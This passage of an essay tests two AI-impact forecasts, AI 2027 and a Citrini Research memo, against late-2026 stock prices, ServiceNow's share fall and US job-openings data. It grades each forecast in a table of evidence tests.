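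### Two passages put to the test

*AI 2027* and the Citrini memo both cover late 2026, so readers can now compare them with events. *AI 2027* describes a stock market that has risen 30% in 2026, a job market "in turmoil" for junior software engineers, good pay for people who can manage AIs, and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Citrini Research imagines two news reports from October 2026. In one, ServiceNow announces slower growth in new contracts and a 15% cut in staff, and its shares fall 18%. In the other, American job openings drop below 5.5 million, leaving about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening.

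| Test | *AI 2027*, late 2026 | Citrini memo, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Pass. The authors say they aim for accuracy. | Partial pass. Citrini denies predicting but gives exact figures. |
| Necessary steps | Partial pass. The ending needs better AI, but not the protest or the rise in share prices. | Pass. The rest of the story clearly depends on office workers losing their jobs. |
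| Independent evidence | Fail. The passage has one footnote, on military contracts, and none on jobs or shares. | Fail. Citrini made up the headlines and gives no data for them. |
| Resolvable predictions | Partial pass. Anyone can check the 30%, but "in turmoil" has no criterion. | Pass. The figures and dates are mostly clear. |
| Rival story | Fail. Both endings follow from this same passage. | Fail. The memo has only one story. |
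| Past cases | Partial pass. The S&P 500 has gained 30% in a calendar year only five times since 1950. | Partial pass. Job openings have fallen this fast before, but without starting such a crisis. |
| Author's gain | Partial pass. The authors want AI to slow down, but this passage is not very alarming. | Partial pass. A dramatic memo attracts readers to an investment newsletter. |
| Published errors | Pass. The authors grade their predictions and publish the data. | Fail. The memo includes no plan for checking it later. |

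As of the end of October, share prices were below the forecasts in both passages, but Citrini's was much closer. The S&P 500 closed at 7,693 on 29 October, within 4% of the 8,000 in the memo. The 30% rise over the year in the other passage would have taken it to about 8,900.

Citrini also seemed right about ServiceNow. Its shares fell 26.5% on 29 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). Writing before the market opened that day in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, Moadel (2026) blamed slower contract growth, as Citrini had. An author who names the right company, month and immediate cause eight months ahead deserves some credit.

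The fall is much weaker evidence for the rest of Citrini's story. In the memo, ServiceNow suffers because its customers are laying off staff and cancelling licences. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the real company's revenue was 20.5% higher than a year earlier. The chip designer Marvell lost 13% the same day as ServiceNow, but in Citrini's story AI hardware suppliers keep thriving.

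The jobs data are a better test because everything later in the memo depends on layoffs, and Citrini was badly wrong about them. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, 40% more than the memo's upper limit (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026). Citrini dated its headline to October, and a report published that month would cover August, but August still had 7.19 million openings. Rugaber (2026) reported in *US job postings jumped sharply in September* that openings outnumbered unemployed people.

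Citrini was also wrong about which jobs would disappear. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that much of October's increase in openings came from fields that seem vulnerable to AI. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The layoff rate was 1%, close to a historic low. Citrini was right that hiring would be weak, but Rugaber notes that it had been sluggish for nearly three years, so it was already weak when the memo came out.

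A fall in job openings would not have been strong evidence for the memo. By Irwin's figures, openings fell from 7.5% of all jobs in March 2022 to 4% in December 2025 without causing the collapse that Citrini describes. The layoffs could still come later than in the memo, but they would have to start soon to fit its crash date of November 2027.

The same data can't show whether *AI 2027* was right about junior software engineers, because they group these workers with the rest of professional services. A poor year for shares would also be only weak evidence against the scenario's ending. A reader who checked only the most striking predictions would have trusted the Citrini memo more after ServiceNow's fall, even though the layoffs that were supposed to cause it had not happened.
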